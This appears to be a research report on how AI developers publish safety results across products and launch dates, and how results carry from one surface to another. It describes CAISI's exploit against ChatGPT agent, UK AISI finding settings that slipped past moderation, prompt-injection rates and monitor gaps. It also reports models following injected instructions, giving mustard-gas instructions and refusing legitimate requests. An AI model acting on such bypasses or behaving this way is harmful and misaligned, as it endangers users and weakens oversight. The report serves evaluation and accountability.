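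The rule also makes grading harder, because the grader, usually another AI model, has to find one bad reply among many. Anthropic acknowledges that such graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses, or prefer models made by the same company. They may also pass an answer as safe if it begins with a warning and then gives the harmful details. Anthropic therefore recommends checking the grader against human experts.

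Anthropic also argues against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test but fail the people who most need a helpful answer. This matters especially in long conversations, where a person in distress may depend on how the model continues after the first difficult message. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and documenting the test's configuration so that others can repeat it.

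The paper also reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, temporarily halted many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed access. This was a reasonable precaution, since an agent under test can attack real systems. But browsing agents depend on internet access, so such a pause can leave less safety evidence about them than about chat. A report on a model tested during the pause would need to state which tests Anthropic had left out or replaced with simulations.

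### Test length in current reports

Some developers already report short and long tests separately, as Anthropic does for single-turn and multi-turn safety tests in its card for Claude Opus 4.6. xAI doesn't state the length of the exchanges in its audit of Grok 4.20, and such omissions are probably more common among open models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of 500 widely downloaded models and found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers and leave out the conditions under which safety weakens, such as escalation over several turns.

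"Multi-turn" could mean three short messages or a whole day's work. A useful description of multi-turn testing would give the typical and longest test lengths in both turns and tokens, the product's context window size, and the failure rate at each of several lengths. Readers also need to know whether the earlier replies came from the tested model or the testers, and whether the failure rate is per reply or per conversation.

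When a conversation outgrows the context window, some products pass the model only a condensed history. A model that receives a summary after 100,000 tokens may no longer see the message in which the user mentioned being 14 or described a plan to hurt someone. API tests that send the full history would not detect this, so developers also need to report whether and how the product shortened the conversation, and run at least some of the long tests with that shortening switched on.

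## Surfaces added or first tested after launch

Developers rarely release a model on all its deployment surfaces on the same day. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through the API, but not yet in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). Developers publish safety reports on a separate schedule, so a reader who wants to know what evidence was public when a surface opened has to compare the dates.

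### Opening dates and publication dates

The table lists six launches whose dates appear on OpenAI's or Anthropic's own pages. The third column gives the date of the first published safety results for the product or the model behind it. A negative number means the results were published before the launch.

| Surface | Opened to users | First safety results | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 |
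| Claude in Chrome, pilot with 1,000 users | 25 August 2025 | 25 August 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, updated default model | 3 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 in the API and Codex, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |

Four of the gaps are zero because the developer published its results with the launch. In the fifth row, OpenAI published results for the GPT-5.6 models 13 days before most ChatGPT users could choose them. That doesn't show that it had tested the ChatGPT version by then.

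The 24-day gap is between OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, made to improve its responses to people in distress, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the test results. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and says the update cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The addendum compares the new version with the 15 August version, partly on test sets that OpenAI created for the purpose. Readers therefore learned how the August version did on these tests 73 days after its date, when it was no longer the default. OpenAI may have run most of the tests before 3 October, so the delay is not evidence of late testing. It had also written in the original GPT-5 card that it was still working on better benchmarks for this area.

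Six launches by two companies are too few to show how long the typical gap is. The table also favours developers that report promptly, because it omits surfaces without published results, which have no second date. Anthropic's extension of voice mode to Opus and Sonnet and OpenAI's release of GPT-Live-1 to outside developers are missing for this reason.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune reported on 9 April that Google had still not published one (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

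On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations" before its release, and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to test.

If the tests were complete, Google had the results when it launched the model. Writing them up takes time, but Google chose the launch date. Its explanation addresses the worry that nobody had tested the model, but not why Google made it available before the report was ready.

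Google had promised such reports three times. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish one for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn call the missing card an apparent violation. The passages they quote set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report would still keep the promise. But customers choose a model and build on it in its first weeks, and a later report can't help them decide.

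Outsiders had to rely on Google's own account of its tests. That complaint is better supported than the one Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made to Fortune, that nobody would put a car on the market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison fits an untested product better than one tested in private.

Google later published safety results for the model, since Google DeepMind was relying on them by October 2025 in its card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The first results came at least nine days after launch.

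Nolan and Kahn also report that OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after releasing the product.

### Staged releases and quiet openings

A developer can also plan to keep testing after the first users get access. In a staged release, it opens a product to a limited group, says that testing is still under way, and uses what it learns to decide when to expand access.

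On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners access to GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), included a plan for general availability, and OpenAI wrote in the accompanying system card that it would continue testing during the preview. It warned partners that its safeguards might block or delay legitimate requests while it refined them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026).

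IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluated the models before the public launch. A White House official said that OpenAI needed no permission to release them. On 9 July OpenAI released the models more widely and published a full report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

In a preview like this, partners who do security work can quickly show a developer that its filters block legitimate requests. But they could reveal little about emotional reliance in ordinary chat, because they were not teenagers or people in distress and had access through the API and Codex. OpenAI also picked them because it trusted them, so they were unlikely to attack the safeguards as a criminal would.

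A staged release can begin inside the company. OpenAI restricted its employees' use of GPT-6 Astra at first, then made it more widely available to them as a coding agent. OpenAI says this experience shaped its safeguards for customers, including a system for monitoring misaligned actions that it modelled on its internal one.

Anthropic published two rounds of prompt injection tests for its browser extension. These are a clearer example of evidence from successive stages, because readers of the second round could see what had changed since the first.

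When Claude's voice mode became available on Opus and GPT-Live-1 became available in the API, neither company said whether safety testing was complete, still under way or unnecessary. In a staged release, by contrast, a developer that announces a preview tells readers what to expect next. The release may still produce no useful evidence, but readers can notice if the promised tests never appear.

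Some surfaces launch with incomplete safety information. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026 to add information about API safeguards, according to a note quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. The original card evidently lacked some information relevant to API customers. A description of safeguards does not show that they were tested on the API.

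OpenAI's reporting was more complete for GPT-6.2. It published a card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Six days later, it released a third version for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, built on Sol and adapted for everyday use, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026). OpenAI gave this version its own safety scores, which Mynavi News reported on 24 November, about a day after the release. In difficult conversations with users under 18, the new version followed the safety policy 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% before.

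The chat version also handled harmful requests that combine text and images better than GPT-6 Sol did, except on extremism, where it did slightly worse. It refused slightly more legitimate requests in a test of difficult prompts. These details come from *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, an article on the Polish technology site GeekWeek. OpenAI relied on safeguards matching those of Astra and Sol for biology and cybersecurity.

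GeekWeek also reports that the chat version reaches the High level for AI self-improvement. According to passages of the card quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI had placed only GPT-6.2 Astra at that level and GPT-6.2 Sol below it. GeekWeek may have confused the chat version with Astra, since three versions share one name, or OpenAI may have rated the chat version differently from the model it started from.

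### CAISI's tests of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT agent and found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. It had already used early access to the agent to learn how the system was built. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used the vulnerabilities to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

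CAISI at first believed that OpenAI's protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. After further analysis, CAISI built an exploit that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

CAISI's 50% figure is the success rate of one elaborate exploit against the whole ChatGPT agent product with its full protections running. It is not comparable with the prompt-injection scores in the ChatGPT agent card, because OpenAI measured the model's resistance without all of those protections. It also does not measure the share of ordinary users an attacker could have reached.

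OpenAI published its account on 12 September, 57 days after it released the agent. Some delay was justified, because describing the vulnerabilities before fixing them would have helped attackers. But the fix took one business day, which doesn't explain most of the 57 days. OpenAI does not say when it learned of the vulnerabilities or whether anyone had exploited them, so readers can't tell how long users were exposed.

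If the early version had the same vulnerabilities, CAISI might have found them before launch with more time. The case is strong evidence that the tests in the launch report were not enough, but weaker evidence that the vulnerabilities could be found only after release.

The same is true of UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some described product settings that let harmful content pass in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the complete product was especially useful for finding these.

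OpenAI concludes that ongoing collaborations can go deeper than single pre-launch evaluations. Its evidence supports longer testing with more access, since UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and worked without the threat of an account ban, but it does not support starting later, because UK AISI began two months before the first of the two releases. Both institutes also depend on the companies' consent, as the arrangements are voluntary, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

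### What testing after launch can find

In December 2025 OpenAI released a security update for ChatGPT Atlas, its AI browser, after its own automated red teaming found a new class of prompt-injection attacks. CyberScoop reported that the update combined a newly trained model with stronger safeguards around it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), OpenAI regards prompt injection as a threat that is unlikely to disappear soon. If so, the results published at a browser agent's launch become less informative as attackers improve, even if the product doesn't change.

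Some tests, such as OpenAI's tests of Astra and GPT-Live, use real conversations, which developers can't collect until people have used that type of product. Testing a new model can also expose a weakness in one already on sale. In its desktop pilot for Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had similar problems.

The other reason is that some failures are rare. Suppose a browser agent does something harmful in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions. A test of 123 such sessions, the number of cases in Anthropic's launch test of Claude in Chrome, has about a 1.2% chance of including even one failure. If 1,000 pilot users run ten sessions each, the chance is about 63%. Testers compensate for small samples by choosing difficult cases, but only for dangers they have thought of.

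The calculation shows how likely a failure is to happen during a pilot, but the failure may go unnoticed. For example, a user may not realise that an agent has forwarded a private email. Attackers also have little reason to prepare an attack against a product with 1,000 users, so attacks may not appear until it has millions.

The strongest objection to testing after launch is that users bear the harm while the developer learns. That may be acceptable for mistakes that someone can notice and reverse, if users know they are in a pilot. It is much harder to accept when a model might help someone make a biological weapon, because one failure could be irreversible. Developers therefore have good reason to finish dangerous-capability tests before launch, including on the configuration with the most access. OpenAI published hacking results for Astra two days before the launch and said they reflected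 a special form of access, not the default production configuration.

For other risks, testing after launch works best as an addition to earlier tests. It gives outsiders useful evidence only if the developer publishes the date each surface opened, the tests still outstanding on that date, and their results, including failures. For a security flaw, readers also need the dates of discovery and repair to work out how long users were exposed. They cannot work this out from OpenAI's account of the CAISI tests.

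### Update cards and change logs

Developers publish later results either in a new document or by revising the old one, and OpenAI does both. In late November 2026, four of the eight recent reports listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page were updates or addenda to earlier reports.

Developers can use an update card to avoid repeating what hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. To learn which measures protect GPT-5.2, a reader also has to consult those cards, and the word "largely" doesn't specify which parts differ.

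For its August 2026 GPT-5.6 update, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available in the product, which it says cover the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest. The update therefore gives no safety scores for higher reasoning settings. OpenAI also said its safeguards were the same as in the GPT-5.6 card.

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update for its two smaller GPT-6 models, 15 days after adding them to the Astra card. The update covers challenging requests, users under 18, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, simulated conversations about mental health, and whether the models respect blocked commands and warnings. OpenAI had already covered many of these subjects in September.

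OpenAI probably issued the update because the models had reached a new surface. They were not in ordinary chat in September, and GeekWeek reports that GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's users in October. If the update accompanied that release, OpenAI retested the models for chat instead of relying on the September results. Readers cannot tell from the title alone whether the models, the surface or both had changed. OpenAI published another addendum for Luna on 29 October, so a customer who wanted Luna's full record had to find at least three documents published within six weeks.

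Revising a card in place keeps everything in one document, but readers then need a log of the changes. OpenAI's log for the Astra card has six entries in its first 26 days. Two, from 9 September, concern explanations. OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and stressed that observing no failures does not establish reliability. It also removed a comparison chart it thought confusing.

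On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the test. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. The log entry gives the cause but not the old and new values, so readers can't tell from it whether the error had overstated or understated Astra's performance. On the same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests and placed Astra's scores on the new versions in the appendix. The card therefore contains results from two versions of some tests, and only the newer results are suitable for comparing Astra with Sol and Luna.

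Scores for older models can also change. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. So an improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra may be measured against a version of Sol that OpenAI had updated since July. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between the two in September, but readers can't check it against the July card without knowing which snapshot OpenAI used.

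OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also opens with a change log. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI softened a passage on AI self-improvement on launch day, changing a development it had described as coming to one that might happen someday. The newsletter considers the difference minor, but it matters for anyone quoting the card, because two people who read it that day could report OpenAI's expectations differently and both be accurate.

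Outside trackers provide a partial check on such edits. ConductAtlas shows the old and new text of a changed page side by side, and it recorded a later edit to the GPT-5.5 card as a change to links that left the safety disclosures unchanged. Trackers compare only the text, so they can't detect a change to the model that the developer didn't document.

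## When a result from one surface can stand for another

A developer that ran 20 safety tests in four modalities, with four sets of tools and over three access routes, would face 20 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 960 combinations. Some of these don't exist, since a product may not offer voice mode with a terminal, but running each test with safeguards on and off would double the count. Human testers, unlike automated tests, cannot cover many combinations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside organisations had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. An EU code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but covering all 960 combinations in 20 days would still mean testing 48 a day.

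Varying one thing at a time would cut the number of test runs from 960 to 180. A developer would start with text chat without tools in an app, then try three other modalities, three other tool sets and two other routes, for nine configurations in all. The developer would have to infer the other 780 results by assuming that the changes don't interact. Sometimes they do. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash became much less safe when Pan and colleagues combined text with a picture, video or recording.

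Some reuse of results across surfaces is therefore unavoidable, and the EU's code, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, allows for it. Developers don't have to repeat assessments that are "still appropriate" to a model's risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But under the code, they should also consider the software around the model and run lighter evaluations at set points, such as when the actions available to the model change.

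### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is what a model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it, such as finding a security flaw, while a disposition is what it tends to do, such as refusing a request or asking before it makes a payment.

Configurations can often be ranked by capability. If one has all of another's tools plus others, its user can ignore the extra tools and do at least as well, so a low score for the stronger configuration is an upper limit for the weaker one. The ranking fails if the extra tools reduce performance, as may have happened when ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on two of SecureBio's question sets.

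Dispositions have no such order. Gringras found that under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 became less likely to resist a user's opinion, while Llama 4 became more likely to. A hacking score for the most capable agent would not help predict whether a voice assistant will notice that it is talking to a child.

When OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to a version of o3 in May 2025, it applied o3's ratings of below High for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement to the agent. According to its addendum on o3 Operator (OpenAI, 2025), it also checked the biology rating directly, and the agent scored lower than o3. But it tested the agent itself on refusals, harmful tasks, confirmations and prompt injection. In 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content, the agent's safety score was within one percentage point of o3's. In the other, which covered one type of personal data, the agent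 scored 92% and o3 scored 100%. Without the number of prompts, readers can't rule out chance, but reusing o3's score would have hidden the difference.

The distinction is less clear in practice because test scores can mix the two. Gringras cites research showing that scores on safety benchmarks closely track general ability. Capability scores also depend on how testers ask the questions. When five models had to write their answers instead of choosing from a list, their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 9.2 points.

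### The surfaces share the same weights

GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, was available in a terminal, in code editors, on the web, through GitHub and in the ChatGPT mobile app. OpenAI described the model's safety measures in a single addendum. Applying one test result to all five surfaces assumes that they run the same model and that its weights largely determine the behaviour in question.

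Two surfaces can share a product name but run different models. When OpenAI moved Operator to o3, the API version stayed on GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the o3 version avoided unsafe answers 97% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of known jailbreaks, compared with 37% for the GPT-4o version. An API customer who relied on the o3 score would have greatly overestimated how well their version resisted these jailbreaks.

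The assumption about behaviour is fairly safe for plainly harmful requests, which most models in *MUSE* refused about as often in speech or images as in text. It is much weaker for other dispositions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, repeated secrets far more often in speech than in text. The form of the answer can also matter. In Gringras's experiment, the share of safe answers to the bias questions was 4.8 percentage points higher for written answers than for multiple-choice ones, and the gap was wider on the sycophancy questions, although the scoring method differed too.

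Gringras also estimated how dependable a single combined safety score is across scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Such a score could therefore be nearly useless or very dependable, which is a poor basis for applying it to a new surface.

To check the argument, an outsider needs to know which model snapshot, weight precision, system prompt and tools each surface uses. No company in Abraham and Bucknall's survey names its chatbot's snapshot, so outsiders can't even confirm that the weights match.

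### A tested model does the work

GPT-Live, a voice model, hands harder requests to a stronger text model. OpenAI writes that the resulting work "will reflect the safety training of the underlying model". That training protects the user only if the voice model hands over the risky requests, passes on whatever makes them risky, and relays the answer faithfully.

Information can easily get lost in delegation, as the answer options did in the map-reduce experiment. A voice model might, for example, fail to pass on the speaker's age. The best text model that Wang and colleagues tested usually took a child's age into account when a note mentioned it. Delegation could therefore make a voice product safer than the voice model alone, if the voice model passes on what it hears. The GPT-Live card includes no test of whether it does.

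A developer could let others check this argument by publishing, for each type of risk, how often the voice model delegates, what it sends, which model receives it and how the two models score together. The argument may not apply to customers who build on GPT-Live-1 through the API, because they can choose a background model from another company.

### The new model is weaker than one already cleared

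Suppose a model becomes dangerous at capability level *T*. If the older model is below *T* and the new model is no more capable, the new model is also below *T*.

OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests for GPT-Live-1 because the model was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The card does not give GPT-5.5 Thinking's self-improvement rating. If that model were above the threshold, GPT-Live-1 could be weaker and still be above it.

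Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model is below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils (trains to imitate it), fine-tunes or quantises from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capability has risen significantly. The EU code has a related exemption. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Campos, who founded the AI risk management advisory organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and gives the two smaller models similar protections, it has little left to do for them.

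The comparison has to measure the dangerous ability itself, not general scores, and use the configuration that customers get. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding can significantly change performance without any change to the model, so a weaker model with better software could overtake a stronger one. If the older model was above the threshold but acceptable because of its safeguards, the weaker model may need those safeguards too.

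Even then, the conclusion covers only capabilities. A smaller model may be unable to build a weapon but still be more likely to follow a scammer's instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused fewer harmful computer tasks than the more capable Opus models, and in the phone study by Tang and colleagues, the small model GELab-Zero 4B took the unsafe action most often.

The EU exemption makes the argument harder for outsiders to check. Developers normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but not for a model already proven comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says the judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers also need not publish summaries of their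 reports for "similarly safe or safer" models. Readers could therefore lose the public record for the models whose safety the developer has inferred. To check the inference, they would need both models' scores on the relevant tests, in the same scaffold, and the developer's grounds for clearing the stronger model.

### The surface lacks the necessary tools

A developer can argue that it needn't test a surface for a harm that requires a tool the surface doesn't have. OpenAI (2025) explained in its May 2025 addendum on Codex that the first version of its cloud coding agent ran each task in a separate container without internet access. Operator on o3 had no terminal, and GPT-Live's voice models can't execute code.

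The argument works only if nothing else can take the tool's place. The *Preparedness Framework* lists a version of it, called "system architecture", among the safeguards against a misaligned model, which would cause harm by itself, but not among those against malicious users, who can supply the missing tool. A coding agent without internet access can't attack a server, but it can write a program that someone else uses to attack one. Some harms need only ordinary tools, as when Claude Opus 4.6 put instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet.

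Removing an ability reduces harmful actions while the restriction lasts, as when Tang and colleagues withheld the screenshot from phone agents. But that result can't show what the agents would do if they could see the screen again. A developer that relies on the absence of certain tools to prevent harm therefore has to test the agent before adding them.

OpenAI has promised to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before adding tools. Readers could check a promise like this only if the developer listed each surface's tools, permissions and network access, including those of any model that does delegated work. The developer would also need to record when these changed and what it tested before each change.

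### The same safeguards cover every surface

OpenAI says the monitoring, review and enforcement it uses for its text models also apply to GPT-Live. In its *Preparedness Framework*, it expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards, and little new stress-testing of them, because it can reuse safeguards from earlier deployments. Test results for a safeguard carry over only if the safeguard runs on the new surface, recognises harmful content there as reliably as before, and acts in time.

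OpenAI's own comparison of dots and Codex supports the argument, since its filters blocked cyber requests about equally often on both, but both surfaces handle such requests mainly as text. A filter that reads transcripts can't detect from the voice that a speaker is a child. A text product can hold back a reply until a filter has checked it, while GPT-Live's safeguards check speech during the conversation and may interrupt only after the user has heard part of an answer. UK AISI also found product settings in ChatGPT that let harmful content through without triggering moderation, so a product's filter may not check everything.

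A new model can also change what a safeguard has to catch. When OpenAI moved Operator to o3, it kept the same prompt-injection monitor, which it calls the primary layer of defence. In OpenAI's test, the o3 model followed 20% of the injected instructions and the old model 23%. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the successful attacks on the o3 model the monitor caught. Even if the monitor had caught 90% of the successful attacks on the old model, it could do better or worse with o3, because the two models may be vulnerable to different attacks. Developers would need to report the safeguard's miss rate on each surface, measured with the current model.

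### Testing only the most capable configuration

The *Preparedness Framework* contains the best case for concentrating on one configuration. OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could extract from a model, so testers use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. They would also fine-tune the model if OpenAI were releasing the weights. If the result is still below the threshold, weaker products built on the same model should be too, so one set of tests can cover many surfaces. Charnock and colleagues note that testing an ordinary product could give false reassurance, since its guardrails can hide what the model can do.

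OpenAI requires a new assessment if a significant change in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, makes the old one inapplicable. It also regards any single round of tests as a lower bound on capability because scaffolds keep improving, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this. The strongest configuration tested may not be the strongest one possible. xAI's choice to run Grok 4.20's dangerous-capability tests in single-agent mode suggests that testers may not even try the strongest one on sale.

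Gringras, by contrast, considers testing each scaffold configuration a minimum requirement. The evidence comes from tests of bias, misconceptions, sycophancy and refusals, so it is much stronger for dispositions than for weapons capabilities. Gringras leaves open whether tests for catastrophic risks are similarly sensitive to the set-up. Taken literally, the requirement would also mean testing all 960 combinations.

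The EU code requires tests to match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This makes sense if developers use the strongest configuration to establish the limits of a model's capabilities, and test dispositions on the surfaces people use. OpenAI partly accepts this approach for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, arguing in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that measures such as monitoring after release often address this risk better than model evaluations before launch.

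### What a clean text result says about voice

If a model fails on none of 300 text requests, and the trials are independent, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of text requests of that kind. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^300 chance of passing all 300, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

A model could pass 300 text trials without a failure and still fail on 20% of spoken requests. The text trials are evidence about voice only if text and spoken requests can be treated as one population, with the same chance of failure.

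Assuming that text and voice have the same failure rate can change the upper limit on the rate for voice by a factor of ten. Suppose testers run 300 text trials and 30 voice trials and see no failures. If they pool the trials, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.9%. If they treat voice separately, its limit is 9.5%.

Finding no significant difference between text and voice doesn't justify pooling them, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Testers need an equivalence test, in which they decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. Gringras set such a threshold for scaffolds, at two points. A significance test alone would have flagged the small fall under ReAct (*p* = 0.017), which was too small to matter by that threshold.

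Showing that two surfaces give equivalent results takes many trials. If a model fails on about 5% of requests in both text and voice, ruling out a difference of two percentage points takes about 640 separate requests in each, even if the observed rates are identical. Testing both with the same requests can reduce this number. A finding of equivalence applies only to the model and behaviour tested. ReAct was equivalent to direct calls on average, but three of the six models changed by more than two points.

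Testing each of the 960 combinations with 300 requests would take 288,000 requests. If the model failed on 1% of requests in every combination, about 47 of the 960 would still show no failures by chance.

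## Formats for reporting coverage by surface

Since 2025, several research groups have proposed standard formats for safety reports that could give readers the details they need to check an inherited result. Most of these formats focus on the tests a developer ran or the system it sells, so a surface that nobody tested is easy to overlook.

### Describing tests, systems and gaps

STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025 by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, sets out how developers' model reports should describe chemical and biological evaluations. Audit Cards, proposed the same year by Staufer and three co-authors, record the context and method of an assessment. Ghosh and colleagues rate both as covering only part of what a reader needs to know about an evaluation. Formats like these can record the surface each test used, but they have entries only for tests that were run, so they can't by themselves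 show which surfaces went untested.

Evaluation Cards, the format that Ghosh and colleagues built themselves, has a similar limit. It gives every published score a path with five levels. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is filed under the MATH family, a collection by the company Artificial Analysis, the version MATH-500, its advanced section, and the measure "accuracy". None of the levels is the surface, so a refusal score in text and one in voice could share a path unless the developer entered them as separate sections of the benchmark. The software also flags scores that disagree or come from different set-ups, so a reader might notice a gap between text and voice without learning its cause. The format deliberately accepts cards with many empty fields. For the median benchmark, the documentation covered only 10.7% of the items in the format.

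The template in *Blueprints of Trust* describes a system. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider several parts essential:

- an overview of the system's components and the data that flows between them
- the versions of the models
- the intended uses
- a log of known hazards, with the guardrail against each
- a list of the security and safety flaws that the current version fixes

These parts cover much of what differs between surfaces, but the template makes it optional to describe an agent's design, the hosting platform and the software that runs the model. A company could therefore fill in every essential part for a browser agent and leave out most details of its scaffold. The template also doesn't specify whether an app with a voice mode and a browser agent counts as one system or three.

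Gaps in testing are easiest to see in the safety card that Chae and colleagues propose for open-weight models. The developer ticks the tools the model can use, such as code execution, web browsing or a file system. A later section has boxes labelled "Tool-augmented or agentic use not evaluated" and "Multimodal safety (if applicable) not comprehensively tested". The second label is too vague, because it applies whether the developer ran no image tests or many. An unticked box is also ambiguous, because the developer may have tested that use or skipped the question.

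Chae and colleagues also require anyone who fine-tunes a model and publishes the new version to mark which parts of the original card still hold and which need a new test, rather than simply copying the card. The same rule would suit a company that puts its own model on a new surface, but the template isn't meant for closed models that a company hosts itself, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

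### A grid with no overall score

The Scaffold Safety Scorecard, which Gringras proposes as a standard part of model cards, is a grid with a row for each safety benchmark and a column for each way of deploying the model, such as ReAct or map-reduce. Each cell gives the change in the share of safe answers compared with a direct call, with its confidence interval. Green means a fall of no more than two percentage points, amber a fall of two to five, and red a larger fall. The scorecard gives no overall score because the scaffolding experiment couldn't show that one would be reliable.

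Colours can mislead when a cell averages several models. For example, the average change in sycophancy under map-reduce is green, although the fall for Claude Opus 4.6 alone would be red. Gringras therefore adds a second grid that separates the models.

The scorecard also includes the "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine that gives the number of uses per extra failure. It equals 1 divided by the rise in the failure rate. If a model fails on 2% of requests when called directly and 7% in an agent, the rise is 0.05 and the number needed to harm is 1 / 0.05 = 20. A smaller number is worse. For map-reduce, Gringras gives 14, with a confidence interval corresponding to a range of about 12 to 16.

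This number is easier to grasp than a change in odds, but it can mislead in three ways. First, it leaves out the starting failure rate. A rise from 50% to 55% also gives 20, although failures increase by a tenth there and more than triple in the first example. Second, it depends on which models and questions go into the average. Opus alone has a number of about 7 under map-reduce, while Llama 4 has none because it did slightly better than in direct calls. Third, a "use" here is a benchmark question. If only one in 1,000 real requests is harmful, a five-point rise in the failure rate on harmful requests adds one failure per 20,000 requests, not per 20.

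A developer could adapt the grid by replacing the scaffolds with its own surfaces, so that every missing test would leave a visible blank. The developer would have to add dates and modalities, which the original doesn't include, and confirm that each surface worked normally during the test. Gringras reports that in a trial of another scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, the benchmark's strict system prompt stopped the scaffold from working as intended in all ten cases with GPT-5.2. A developer could accurately report such results in the grid, but they would show little about the scaffold.

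### Triggers for logging a change

A grid describes a product on one date, and the product may change a week later. Of the nine companies in the Silent Updates survey, eight keep a public change log, but only two flag changes that bear on safety. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability.** A model's benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or it gains a dangerous capability that it lacked before. The developer has to evaluate it again in full.
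- **Drift.** The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold, for example because it keeps to a required output format less often. The developer has to update its documentation.
- **Component.** The developer changes the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, tools, routing rules, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It has to log the change within a fixed period.

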